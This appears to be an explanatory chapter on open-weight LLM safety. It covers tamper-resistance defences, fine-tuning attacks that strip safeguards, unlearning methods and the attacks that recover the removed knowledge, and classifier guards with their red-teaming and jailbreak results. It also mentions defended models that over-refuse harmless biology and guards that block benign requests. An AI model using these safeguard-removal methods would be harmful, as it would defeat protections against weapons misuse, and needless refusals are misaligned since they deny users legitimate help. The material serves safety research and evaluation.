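*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal activity on harmful questions resembles random noise. The retests mostly used the kinds of attack that the defences were originally claimed to withstand.

RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on as many as 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues used the same model, code and settings, but shuffled the training examples and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates (which control how far each step moves the weights), the most harmful of the five resulting models was almost as harmful as a model with no defence.

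TAR failed in the same way. The original paper had reported that two attacks left the model's biosecurity score near the level of random guessing and that a third raised it to about 45%. Over five runs, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the score of the original Llama 3. The published figures were within the range of the new runs, so the first team had measured correctly but had not repeated the attacks often enough to account for an attacker who tries several times.

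Other small changes also affected the results. Training with a widely used program broke both defences more consistently than training with the original teams' own code, and a minor change to the training settings also broke TAR more consistently. An early TAR model scored about 25% on biosecurity in the standard format, but over 45% when the researchers put the questions in Llama 3's normal chat format and read the model's full answers. A later version fixed this but was overcautious about harmless biology.

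Qi and colleagues also found a likely reason for TAR's apparent strength. The first few steps of some attacks produced enormous gradients, which threw the weights off course and spoiled the rest of the run. An attack that avoided this early instability recovered most of the knowledge. Fine-tuning on data unrelated to the forbidden subject largely restored it as well, which suggests that the model had never lost it. (Whether unlearning can remove knowledge more completely is a separate question.)

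Qi and colleagues advise developers to narrow their claims about durability by specifying which kinds of tampering a safeguard is supposed to withstand, and then to test those claims more thoroughly, with repeated runs and varied settings. They compare this with the rating of safes, in which a safe may be certified only to withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. They also warn about averages. A later version of the TAR paper averaged results over 28 attacks, but 20 of these were variations on fine-tuning with a single biology dataset. Because an attacker needs only one method that works, the worst result matters more than the mean.

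Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) applied much of this advice in *TamperBench*, a common set of tests for 21 open-weight models. They tampered with each model in nine ways, trying many settings for each. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general exam, because a broken model that agrees to everything is of little use to an attacker.

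For all 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training. Only TAR clearly improved the worst-case score, by 0.12. But even before any tampering, the TAR model scored about 18% on the general exam, compared with 45% for the ordinary model, partly because it gave answers in the wrong format.

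The researchers then applied seven defences themselves to three models. One defence, meant to degrade a model when someone fine-tunes it maliciously, left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. None of the seven withstood the full set of attacks without a serious loss of ability.

Two defences did better against a weaker attack, which lasted at most 64 steps and used training data that was only 2% harmful. After tuning, a defence called Booster reduced the harmfulness score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and a variant of TAR reduced it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.39 to 0.22. This attack is closer to what might happen if some harmful text slipped into the claims records that the insurance firm uses to fine-tune Alder, so a defence that fails against a hostile user could still be useful to the firm.

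*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that safeguards against harmful fine-tuning also remain fragile under tampering that involves no training and takes fewer resources.

### A stronger defence with a known way around it

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly earlier defences fail. They fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B until each version answered 60% of the biosecurity questions correctly. At the attacker's best setting, this took about 10 steps for the undefended model. It took between 20 and 66 steps for models with one of nine defences that developers can add after pretraining, with TAR taking the most. Casper and colleagues found that the best defence in outside tests lasted several hundred steps, though developers often report resistance to thousands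 or tens of thousands of training examples.

Rosati and colleagues' own defence, SpecDef, makes training unstable without changing the model's answers. It greatly enlarges some of the numbers that determine how strongly certain layers respond, and adds other layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. As a result, the loss curves much more steeply as the weights change.

An example with one weight shows why steepness matters. If the loss is ½Lx², where L is the steepness and x is the weight's distance from its best setting, a training step of size η changes x to (1 − ηL)x. With L = 1 and η = 0.5, each step halves the distance. With L = 10,000, the same step multiplies the distance by −4,999, so the weight moves further away with every step and training fails. To avoid this, the attacker has to use steps thousands of times smaller, which hardly change the rest of the model.

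SpecDef's results are far better than TAR's. In the biosecurity tests, every attempt to retrain a model protected by a strong enough version of SpecDef wrecked the model, usually within about 10 steps. The protected model's scores on general tests stayed within about one percentage point of the original's, and applying SpecDef to ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model took less than 15 seconds.

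But the same paper proves that a knowledgeable attacker can undo it by making the model larger, which restores normal training speed. The work required rises only in proportion to the added size. The proof covers a broad class of defences that slow training down, so a stronger setting only increases the attacker's work. The researchers therefore recommend such methods for preventing accidents, not as security against a capable opponent. Removing information from a model may not provide that security either. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the absence of information at release doesn't guarantee slow retraining. This result matters mainly for models with filtered pretraining data.

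### How much a removable safeguard holds back

The importance of durability depends on what the model could do without its safeguards. Researchers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, call the difference the safety gap. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, estimate a model's effective dangerous capability as

accuracy on questions about hazardous subjects × share of dangerous requests answered

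The safety gap is how much this product increases when someone removes the safeguards. For biology, it was measured in five Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly affected it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, but the modified ones answered up to 95%.

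If both the smallest and the largest model answered 95% of requests, their products would be about 0.52 and 0.81. Before the removal, most of the models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. The 70-billion-parameter model scored higher because it already answered more of the requests. Someone who tested only the released versions would therefore see little difference in danger between a small Llama and a very large one. The gap also widened with size in Qwen 2.5, the other model family tested.

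The product is a rough measure. A model that knows nothing still gets a sizeable score if it always complies, because some of its guesses will be right. The accuracy questions are also harmless, and a model that answers them well might still give poor instructions for building a weapon. Removing safeguards by fine-tuning also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but the drop was smaller in the larger models, which have the most dangerous knowledge.

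### Is it worth raising the cost?

Enough retraining can undo any safeguard in the weights, so hardening can only aim to stop attackers with limited budgets. Tamirisa and colleagues don't try to stop attackers who can spend a significant fraction of the cost of pretraining, because those attackers could train a new model without safeguards.

A safeguard that can be broken can still prevent harm, but only if it makes attacks much more expensive. Thousands of fine-tuning steps may cost only tens of dollars, so raising the number an attacker needs from 10 to 66 adds almost nothing to the cost. Raising the cost of an attack from $20 to $2,000 would stop a casual attacker but probably not an organised group. The attacker may also need harmful training data and some expertise, though Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the data is a real obstacle.

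It also takes only one person to remove a model's safeguards for everyone, because that person can publish the result and others can download it without doing any training. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. To keep a dangerous ability out of circulation, a defence would have to stop even the most capable person willing to share their work.

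Making a fix harder to train away helps more against accidental removal than against deliberate attacks. If a hardened Alder keeps its refusals through an ordinary round of fine-tuning, the insurance firm benefits even though an expert could remove them. Qi and colleagues count this kind of protection as progress, as long as developers don't present it as security against attackers.

Hardening Alder after release also leaves the original version in circulation, and the firm might keep using the original if the hardened version lost as much general knowledge as Llama 3 did under TAR. Hardening could do more for a later, more capable Alder if the developer applied it before release, because an attacker who went back to the old version would lack the new abilities.

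## Can dangerous knowledge be removed from a trained model?

Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that retraining won't bring it back, whereas hardening tries to make the model difficult to retrain. Existing unlearning methods can lower a model's score on questions about a dangerous subject to the level of guessing. In most tests, however, a little fine-tuning restored much of the knowledge, which suggests that it had remained in the weights. A more durable method exists, but at full strength it takes more than half as much computation as training the model again.

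### The ideal and the usual test

Research on unlearning began with a privacy problem. European data protection law lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, and researchers wondered how a company could do that after training a model on it. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition. The developer splits the training data into a forget set, which the model should unlearn, and a retain set, which is everything else. Perfect unlearning would produce a model that behaves as if it had been trained only on the retain set.

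Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, state a stricter version that applies to the weights. Their example is the year in which the World Health Organization was founded, 1948. Imagine that the true answer had been 1949 and that the model had learned that instead. If unlearning really removes the fact, the final weights should give no clue as to which year the model once knew. In symbols,

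I( U(θ), Y ) = 0

where Y is the answer, θ is the set of weights before unlearning, U is the unlearning procedure, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

Developers can rarely test whether a model meets either ideal. To compare the result with a model that never saw the data, they would have to train that second model, and unlearning is supposed to avoid that expense. Dangerous knowledge also has no clearly defined forget set, because a model may have learned virology from thousands of papers, textbooks and web pages. Safety researchers therefore collect one sample of text that represents the unwanted ability and another that represents what the model should keep. They train the model on these samples and then test it with questions. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025), most tests of whether an ability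 is gone use multiple-choice questions, and few use open answers. Such tests measure the model's outputs, which are weaker evidence than either definition requires.

### From gradient ascent to RMU

Suppose Alder's developer wants the model to forget how to work with dangerous viruses. The developer collects research papers on these viruses as the forget set and uses Wikipedia articles as the retain set.

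The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. It minimises

L_GA(θ) = E[ log π_θ(y | x) ]

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to a passage y after the text x. Ordinary training raises this probability and gradient ascent lowers it. But a logarithm has no lower limit, so the training has no natural stopping point. A passage that the model can no longer predict keeps pushing on the weights as hard as before. Zhang and colleagues found that the model's usefulness soon dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Adding ordinary training on the retain set usually helps.

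Their own method, negative preference optimisation (NPO), takes the DPO loss used in safety training and drops the wanted answer, leaving only the rejected one:

L_NPO(θ) = (2/β) · E[ log( 1 + r^β ) ], with r = π_θ(y | x) / π₀(y | x)

As before, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original model and β is a positive constant. The loss cannot fall below zero, and the weight update from each passage is 2r^β / (1 + r^β) times as large as under gradient ascent. At the start r is 1, so the updates are the same size. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made every token of a 100-token passage about 40% less likely. Then r is about e⁻⁵⁰ and r^β is about 0.007, so the update from that passage is only about 1.3% as large as under gradient ascent.

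Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget some of 200 invented authors. Earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth of the material, and versions of NPO were the first to give reasonable results when removing half. However, the model had learned about these authors through fine-tuning, and knowledge from pretraining may be harder to remove.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its output. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe an early form called CUT, which pushed the activity from that of an "expert" towards that of a "novice". The version in common use, which *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets out, pushes it in a random direction:

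L(θ) = E‖ h(x_f) − c·u ‖² + α · E‖ h(x_r) − h₀(x_r) ‖²

Here x_f is text from the forget set and x_r is text from the retain set. The activity at one chosen layer is h in the model being trained and h₀ in a frozen copy of the original. The target for dangerous text lies along u, a random direction that stays fixed during training, and c sets how far along it. The forget term, which comes first in the loss, is small when dangerous text produces activity close to this target. The retain term is small when harmless text produces nearly the same activity as in the original model, and α sets the weight of this term.

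Real activity consists of thousands of numbers for each token, but two are enough to show the procedure. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so the target is (6, 8). The forget document is a paper about a dangerous virus, and Alder's activity at one of its tokens starts at (1, −2). The forget term for that token is (1 − 6)² + (−2 − 8)² = 125. Training might move the activity to (5.5, 7.4), which reduces the term to 0.61. Every other token in the paper has the same target, so the later layers receive nearly the same signal whatever the paper is about, and they can do little with it.

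The harmless document is a Wikipedia article about bridges. The activity for one of its tokens starts at (2, 1) in both Alder and the frozen copy, so the retain term is 0. Suppose the changes made for the virus paper move Alder's activity for this token to (2.5, 2). The retain term rises to 0.5² + 1² = 1.25, and with α at 10 it adds 12.5 to the loss, so training moves the activity back towards (2, 1). Alder loses harmless knowledge along with the dangerous kind if α is too small, but if α is too large, the activity for the dangerous text stays close to where it started.

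*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) showed theoretically that this steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, so the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers. Li and colleagues needed to update only three neighbouring layers to get their results, so the method takes little compute, but the rest of the model keeps whatever it learned in pretraining. Circuit breaking is a similar method that turns the activity away from its old direction instead of towards a random target.

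### What a score near 25% means

Li and colleagues also created the test that most of this research uses, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). Experts wrote its multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. Publishing truly dangerous questions would help attackers, so the experts chose knowledge that leads to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or is one component of it, and removed anything they judged too sensitive. The first version had 4,157 questions. The version now in use has 1,273 in biology, 1,987 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026).

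The biology part, WMDP-Bio, follows the stages of developing a biological weapon, from idea and design to building, testing and release. It focuses on diseases that could spread from person to person.

Testers count whichever of the four options the model considers most likely, so a model can't hide its knowledge by refusing. With 1,273 questions, luck alone would usually put a guesser between about 22.6% and 27.4%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

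k + (1 − k)/4

The open-weight model Zephyr-7B originally scored 65.5%, which by this formula means it could answer about 54% of the questions without guessing. After CUT it scored 29.3%, which means it could answer about 6%. Its score on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

Li and colleagues checked whether the knowledge was hidden rather than removed. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the model's internal activity, but these did only slightly better than guessing. On a larger model, an automated search for a jailbreak prompt failed after more than seven hours, although it had quickly succeeded before unlearning. They also tested 122 biology questions that they had judged too sensitive to publish, and the scores were similar to those on WMDP-Bio. At the time, it was reasonable to think the method had removed the knowledge.

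But a low score can also mean that the model no longer processes such questions properly. A model that had lost only its knowledge of biology might still score above 25% by using clues such as the length of the options, which O'Brien and colleagues exploited. A model that scores exactly 25% may not be processing the question in any useful way, as one would expect if RMU replaces the signal from every dangerous token with the same meaningless one.

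A large share of WMDP's questions depend on knowledge that models learn elsewhere in pretraining, outside the papers and code that researchers use as the forget set. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether the correct answers had any long word in common with those documents. In biology 92.9% did, but in cybersecurity only 46.1% did, and many of the matches were coincidences. If training on the forget set still brings the score down to 25%, it has probably blocked access to the whole subject rather than deleted what the documents taught.

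### Bringing the knowledge back

One way to check an unlearned model for hidden knowledge is to fine-tune it on the forgotten subject and see how quickly its score recovers, though the fine-tuning may simply teach the subject again. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by fine-tuning on some facts and testing on others that can't be inferred from them, such as the dates of unrelated historical events.

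Researchers made Llama-3-8B unlearn a set of facts, then split the set into five groups of 157. They retrained the model on four of the groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. The retraining never included the facts in the fifth group, so if the model could answer questions about them again, it must have kept them. The researchers used plain text for the unlearning but multiple-choice questions for the retraining and testing, to avoid measuring a change in only one format.

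Their measure, the recovery rate, is

accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

Because of guessing, the recovery rate never gets close to zero. If the original model scores 70%, a model that knows nothing would still have a recovery rate of about 36%. Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods: RMU, a form of gradient ascent that also trains on the retain set, and training on wrong answers. They limited each method to a 5% loss of accuracy on other subjects. Every method had a recovery rate of at least 88% for knowledge from pretraining, which included historical dates, general exam questions and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. On historical dates, RMU left much of the knowledge recoverable even when it was applied strongly enough to reduce accuracy on other subjects to 25%.

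The exception was a set of random birthdays that the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the recovery rate for these was below 35%, although for RMU it remained high. Many unlearning benchmarks, including TOFU, also teach a model new facts by fine-tuning and then remove them, so they may overstate how well a method works on knowledge from pretraining. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% on them after retraining on the other groups, so the retraining itself revealed little about them.

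The test can reveal remaining knowledge but cannot prove that none is left. Deeb and Roger point out that an unlearning method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so retraining on some facts might not uncover the rest. The test also doesn't work for skills such as coding, because practising one part of a skill helps with the others.

Other work from the same year reached similar conclusions. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) showed in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples recovered most of the knowledge RMU had hidden, and that specially optimised prompts recovered a good part of it.

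*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) then made the broadest comparison. Che, Casper and colleagues used eight methods to remove biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, saved each model at eight stages of training, and added a published TAR model to make 65 in total. They attacked every model in 11 ways. Five attacks changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model by fine-tuning it, deleting weights or disturbing its internal activity. The table gives WMDP-Bio scores for the best version of several methods, and their MMLU scores before any attack.

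| Method | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% |
| Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% | 59% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% |

Before the attacks, all five methods looked successful. Tampering then restored most of the lost score for every method except TAR. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and for six of the eight methods a single step on 64 examples raised the score by over 25 percentage points. TAR's resistance is less impressive because the model could barely hold a conversation, scoring 1.2 out of 10 on a test of longer answers, compared with 7.8 for the original.

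The comparison is also useful to a developer that only hosts its model. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt attacks. With private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, the figure was 60 of 65. Alder's developer can therefore fine-tune its own copy for a few steps to get a cautious estimate of what future jailbreaks might extract. Che and colleagues tested only versions of one base model, so the pattern may not hold for other base models.

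### Harder tests and newer methods

Research in 2026 has made the tests stricter and removed knowledge slower to recover, though the methods usually make the model somewhat worse. Most of this research still uses models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those companies now offer.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) shows that two unlearning methods can score about the same on a standard test yet differ widely in how much knowledge can still be recovered. On Llama-3-8B, RMU lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 69.1% to 25.0%, and a simplified form of NPO lowered it to 26.1%. The researchers then tried a range of jailbreaks and of hints placed before the question. The most effective of these raised the score to 28.1% for the RMU model and 60.1% for the NPO model.

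RMU's resistance came with damage to harmless knowledge, though. Diamant and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to generate 100 questions on safe biology that lies close to the dangerous kind. The original Llama answered all of them correctly, but after RMU it answered only 26% correctly, and its MMLU score fell from 60.1% to 40.2%. On Zephyr-7B, RMU lowered the MMLU score by only about one point, but the score on the safe biology questions fell from 98% to 47%. General exams include few questions on microbiology, so this kind of damage barely affects their scores. A human expert checked only the matching set on cybersecurity, so the exact biology figures may be somewhat off, but the drop is too large for a few faulty questions to explain.

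The results on RMU and prompts do not fully agree. Diamant and colleagues included the optimised attack that Łucki and colleagues had developed, but no attack got more than 36.4% from their RMU version of Zephyr, much less than the earlier team had got. Differences in how each team trained its model or tuned the attack might explain the gap, and a provider should probably not rely on the more reassuring result.

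RMU still does badly when an attacker can change the weights. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found that fine-tuning raised the RMU version of Zephyr's score on dangerous questions by about 28 percentage points from near chance. The methods that had looked best before the attack tended to lose the most. But a rising score is not always a sign of hidden knowledge. Gradient ascent had broken another version of Zephyr, and fine-tuning partly repaired it, raising its general score from 26.3% to 54.5% and its score on dangerous questions by about 17 points. Recovery tests therefore need to measure general ability as well as dangerous knowledge.

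*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the failures of unlearning to suppressors, which are neurons that keep dangerous knowledge from reaching the output. Strengthening these neurons during training is easier than erasing the knowledge, so the knowledge stays in the model and an attacker has to weaken only the suppressors to recover it. The paper proposes to prevent this by keeping neurons from becoming abnormally active during unlearning.

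*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (November 2026) adds a step to NPO that is meant to slow relearning. With NPO alone, Zephyr's WMDP-Bio score rose from 26% to 51% after three passes through the attacker's data, and to 63% when the attacker had 60 examples. With the added step, 60 examples raised it only to 36%. This is a clear gain against a light attack, but TAR's first results also showed a clear gain, and it is too early to say how long this defence would last.

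Making removed knowledge harder to relearn can also damage a model's other abilities. *SAUL* (2026) tuned several methods until each scored close to 25% on the biology and cybersecurity questions, then compared what else the models had lost. Zephyr scored 41.4% on MMLU after one method designed to resist relearning, compared with about 54% after the other methods shown.

### Copying the model into damaged weights

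In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for why knowledge returns so easily and a more compute-intensive way to prevent it. They trained one small language model on English and Korean, and another on English alone. The English-only model represented ideal unlearning because it had never seen Korean. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs were almost identical to those of the English-only model, so behavioural tests would suggest it had unlearned Korean.

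When the researchers fine-tuned the bilingual model and the model that had never seen Korean on Korean text, the bilingual model learned much faster. They also trained a model with random starting weights to imitate the same English outputs that the bilingual model had imitated, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the model that had never seen it. The two imitators behaved the same way before the Korean fine-tuning, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. Experiments with arithmetic, in which multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, showed the same pattern.

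Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation. It suggests a procedure for real models, for which no ideal version exists to copy. First suppress the knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method, then distil the result into fresh weights. The new model learns what the old one shows, and a well-suppressed model shows very little of the unwanted knowledge. Starting from entirely random weights costs a great deal, so Lee and colleagues developed a version that damages the weights only partly. They call it UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), and it starts the new copy from

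θ_new = (1 − α)·θ_suppressed + α·β·N

Here θ_suppressed is the set of weights after ordinary unlearning, and N is random noise. α controls how much of each old weight to remove, and β controls the strength of the noise. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, a weight of 0.50 paired with a noise value of 0.20 becomes 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.20 = 0.212. The damaged copy then trains on the suppressed model's outputs until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the knowledge it should keep, or has gone through the pretraining data once. A higher α makes the unwanted knowledge slower to relearn, but it also makes this repair training longer.

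At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computing as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it. These results come from small models and from subjects that are easy to separate, such as English and Korean, which overlap far less than ordinary and dangerous biology do.

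The researchers also tried a much lighter version on Gemma-2-2B, a public model from Google, with α at 0.25. They distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining data. The model relearned the biology and cybersecurity in WMDP more slowly in every configuration. But its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and some other methods offered a similar balance of durability and usefulness. Lee and colleagues think more distillation would improve the result, but they did not test this on a model trained for real use.

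Whether UNDO counts as a retrofit depends on how strong a version is used. Alder's developer could run the light version after discovering a problem. If the original training cost $200 million in computing, the strongest version would cost $120–160 million, which is closer to building a new model than to patching an old one. It also needs text similar to the original pretraining data. The insurance firm has neither the data nor the money, so it would have to wait for the developer to publish new weights.

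Developers often distil large models into smaller ones anyway, because small models are cheaper to run. Lee and colleagues suggest unlearning the dangerous knowledge just before distillation, which adds little to the cost. For Alder, this would protect the next small version but not the model already in use.

### What removal cannot prevent

In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that much of the confusion about removal comes from treating a model like a database. Strictly, removal means deleting a document from the training data and training the model again. A developer can't remove a general pattern this way, such as how to synthesise a toxic molecule, because the model learned it from many documents and no one can say exactly which ones to leave out. Leaving out too few lets the ability survive, while leaving out too many removes useful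 knowledge as well. Even perfect removal would leave some routes to a dangerous answer.

A model can also infer information that was missing from its training data. In one of their examples, a company retrains a model without any data about a certain person. A user then gives the model that person's address and a few other details, and the model infers something about the person's health from what it learned about similar people. A model could also fill in a missing step in a laboratory procedure if it has learned the surrounding chemistry. More capable models can probably reconstruct more of what was removed.

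Users can also supply the missing knowledge themselves, for example by pasting in a scientific paper, as O'Brien and colleagues noted. Shumailov and colleagues, cited by Bogen and colleagues, call this "ununlearning" because the model can then behave as if the knowledge had never been removed. A harmless answer may also serve a harmful purpose, and no change to the weights can control how people use it.

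Other researchers' work partly answers these objections. Deeb and Roger accept that safety may not require removal, since making knowledge hard enough to reach could be sufficient. They still prefer removal as a goal because researchers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks. The objection that users can supply the missing knowledge also applies less to beginners than to experts. A user must know which paper to paste in, and unlearning could still deny a beginner the guidance that would have led them to it.

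Developers may not have to list every dangerous fact they want removed. When Li and colleagues used a sample of papers to make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, its scores also fell on 122 unpublished questions about more sensitive material. But the method removed too much, and the model lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

Li and colleagues propose giving the unlearned model to the general public and the full one to approved users, such as virologists and security professionals. A developer can do this with a hosted model by checking who is asking. If it lets approved users download the full weights, it has to trust all of them not to share the file.

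## Can guards around the model make up for flaws inside it?

A guard is a separate system that checks what goes into or comes out of a model. It can stop a hosted model from delivering most harmful answers of the kinds the developer has described in advance, but it also blocks some harmless requests. The developer can retrain the guard within weeks without changing the model's weights. The flaw stays in those weights, so there is no protection when someone runs the model without the guard.

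### One request through a guarded service

Suppose a user asks the hosted Alder for help with a program that scans networks. An input classifier, usually a smaller model trained to sort permitted from restricted text, scores the request first. If the score is low enough, Alder starts to answer. An output classifier scores the answer as Alder writes it and can stop Alder before it finishes.

The service can then release the answer, block it, or hand the request to a weaker model, called a fallback. A fallback makes sense when the developer worries that its strongest model is too capable in some field. The user still gets an answer, but from a model that could do less damage.

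The service also keeps a log so that slower checks can look for misuse spread over many conversations. For Claude Fable 5 and models of similar ability, Anthropic keeps all traffic for 30 days, even when customers use the model through another company's platform.

### From written rules to a threshold

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic trains its guards. The researchers start with a constitution, here a plain-language list of restricted and permitted content. The constitution for chemical weapons lists purifying restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless.

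A language model without safety training then writes questions covering both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They add new attacks that another model invents and a large pool of ordinary harmless text. They then fine-tune a language model to tell harmful text from harmless text.

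The output classifier has to judge an answer before it is complete, so its training loss counts every token:

L = λ · L_text − Σ [ y log pₜ + (1 − y) log(1 − pₜ) ]

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate of the chance of harm after t tokens. L_text is the ordinary loss for predicting text, and λ sets its weight. For a harmful answer, an estimate of 0.9 at some token adds 0.1 to the loss, while an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3, so training rewards early recognition.

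The developer also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the guard steps in. A lower threshold catches more harmful requests and blocks more harmless ones. If p is the share of requests that are harmful, r the share of those that the guard catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then

harmless requests blocked per harmful one caught = f(1 − p) / (r·p)

If Alder receives ten million requests a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, it receives 100 harmful requests a day. The table shows three invented thresholds.

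| Threshold | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | Harmless blocked | Harmless blocked per harmful caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 1,000 (0.01%) | 12.5 |
| Medium | 95 | 5 | 5,000 (0.05%) | 53 |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 200,000 (2%) | 2,020 |

Even at the medium threshold, fewer than 2% of the blocked requests are harmful, so a block is very weak evidence against the user. Moving from the medium to the low threshold catches four more harmful requests but blocks 195,000 more harmless ones, or about 49,000 for each additional harmful request caught. A developer might accept that ratio for biological weapons, especially if blocked users get a decent answer from a fallback.

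### Thousands of hours of attacks

Developers test guards by red-teaming, or asking people to attack the system and report what they find. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours, though it could be between about 3,200 and 7,400, on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

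None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. The best attacker got six answers with detail similar to the unguarded model's, counting all their reports together. If making a weapon took ten steps and an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. Real steps are not independent, and an expert could fill some gaps, but the difficulty of getting every step is why the researchers worry most about universal jailbreaks.

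The guards reduced harmful answers far more than the model's own safety training did. On a sample of the attackers' prompts, a model with no safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and ordinary safety training lowered this only to 14%. An input classifier cut it to 2%, and adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. The 16% and 14% rates are low partly because the attackers had changed the questions to get past the guards.

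However, this prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A later version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of harmless topics and new thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. It refused an extra 0.38% of real conversations and added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. With the constitution that covered all four kinds of weapon, it refused about 1.74%. No human red team had tested this later version.

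*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system. The old output classifier checked the answer without the question, so it could miss harm that was clear only from the two together. The new system uses one classifier that checks both. To save computing, a lighter check runs first and passes on only suspicious exchanges.

In the final version, the first check is a probe, which calculates

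p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is a list of numbers describing the model's internal activity, w and b are learned constants, and σ turns the result into a probability. The model produces a anyway while answering, so the probe costs almost nothing. By the researchers' estimate for one open model, a probe needs about 20,000 times less computing per token than a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so combining their scores works better than using either alone.

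For a month, the new system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on the results. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and together they would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. At those rates, Alder's ten million daily requests would lead to about 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals a day.

| Design | Computing cost (oldest design = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
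|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

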